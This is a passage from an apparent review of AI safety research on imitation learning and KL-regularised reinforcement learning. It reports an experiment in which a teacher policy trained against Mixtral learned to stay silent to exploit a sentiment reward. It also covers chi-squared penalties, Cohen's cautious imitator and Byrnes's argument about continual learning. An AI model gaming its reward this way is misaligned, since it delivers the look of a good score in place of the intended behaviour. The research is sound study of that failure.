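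No computer can run the ideal learner, so the researchers also experimented with a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained a system to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student. The reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. Over each 256-token conversation, the teacher could depart from Mixtral's own predictions by a total of 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the software gave each empty reply half the maximum score.

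Most of the teacher's divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns, because once a conversation is silent, Mixtral gives continued silence a high probability. The silence was no less frequent in longer conversations. Even at 10 nats, the teacher was often silent, though the researchers doubted that one real teacher in 22,000 would keep ignoring a student. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it chose the original Mixtral over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

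The experiment shows that a system can use a small divergence to produce behaviour that looks nothing like a person's. However, a silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the experiment didn't test the claim that policies earning nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more hopeful result, that keeping a system close to its original policy can prevent it from exploiting its reward if developers measure closeness differently. It recommends using the chi-squared divergence instead of KL to compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. When a behaviour goes from a one-in-22,000 chance to a certainty, the KL divergence is 10 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 22,000. The recommended measure worked better than the usual penalty in four realistic settings. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates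 Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo instead left out the KL penalty altogether.

Cohen and colleagues would instead replace the imitator with the cautious one that asks for help. The cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does, as long as the person's policy remains plausible. A system that stays close to this imitator is therefore at least as close to the person, and it can never do anything the person would never do. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The restriction would also limit how far the system could surpass people, though Cohen and colleagues expect it could still do so to a useful extent.

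### Can a pure imitator discover anything new?

Developers could avoid the problems with rewards by using imitation alone. But the system might then be unable to discover anything its experts didn't know, which would make it much less useful.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a pure imitator can't copy the way people learn over months and years. AlphaZero taught itself chess by changing its weights over millions of games, and Byrnes thinks people's brains change in a similar way as they become experts. An imitator's weights stay fixed once training ends. To copy long-term learning, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations and the text in front of it, which Byrnes considers impossible in practice.

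Byrnes illustrates the point with a thought experiment, which nobody has run. Developers train a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then put a textbook on the subject in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the ideas in the book, because each concept depends on earlier ones and the model has to make sense of them all in one pass through its layers every time it writes a token. A human student would also find the book unintelligible at first, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and she could read it easily.

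One commenter on Byrnes's argument replied that a model can write notes to itself. If it works out what a matrix is and writes down a good explanation, it can start from that explanation next time, so it isn't limited to what it can work out in one pass. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook, which the same unchanged network has to understand from the beginning. Another commenter had trained a small network to imitate a standard method of learning which slot machine pays best. The network was trained on runs of only 50 steps, but it went on learning successfully up to the 100th. This is some evidence that a network with fixed weights can copy a simple learning process, but it doesn't show that one can copy the invention of new ideas. Byrnes says that in the published experiments he has seen, the imitators only do things very similar to what their experts did.

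We can't settle the question by looking at the leading models of 2026, because they were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Byrnes expects developers to eventually add a real learning algorithm, one that keeps changing the weights while the system is in use, so he doesn't claim that AI systems will stop making discoveries.

Suppose a system learns to play Pac-Man by copying people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then continues to learn from its score, Byrnes expects it to stop being kind very quickly. Cohen and Hutter's argument for safety would no longer apply, because the system would be trying to score points instead of trying to act like a person.

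A possible reply is that continued learning doesn't have to involve a reward. The imitator that asks for help never stops learning, but it learns only from the expert's answers, so it keeps its guarantees. Some supporters of imitation hope future systems will also copy how people learn, and so make discoveries as people do. Byrnes thinks developers would have to write the learning algorithm into the software themselves. How the system developed would then depend on that algorithm as well as on the people it had copied, and developers would need a separate reason to think the system safe.
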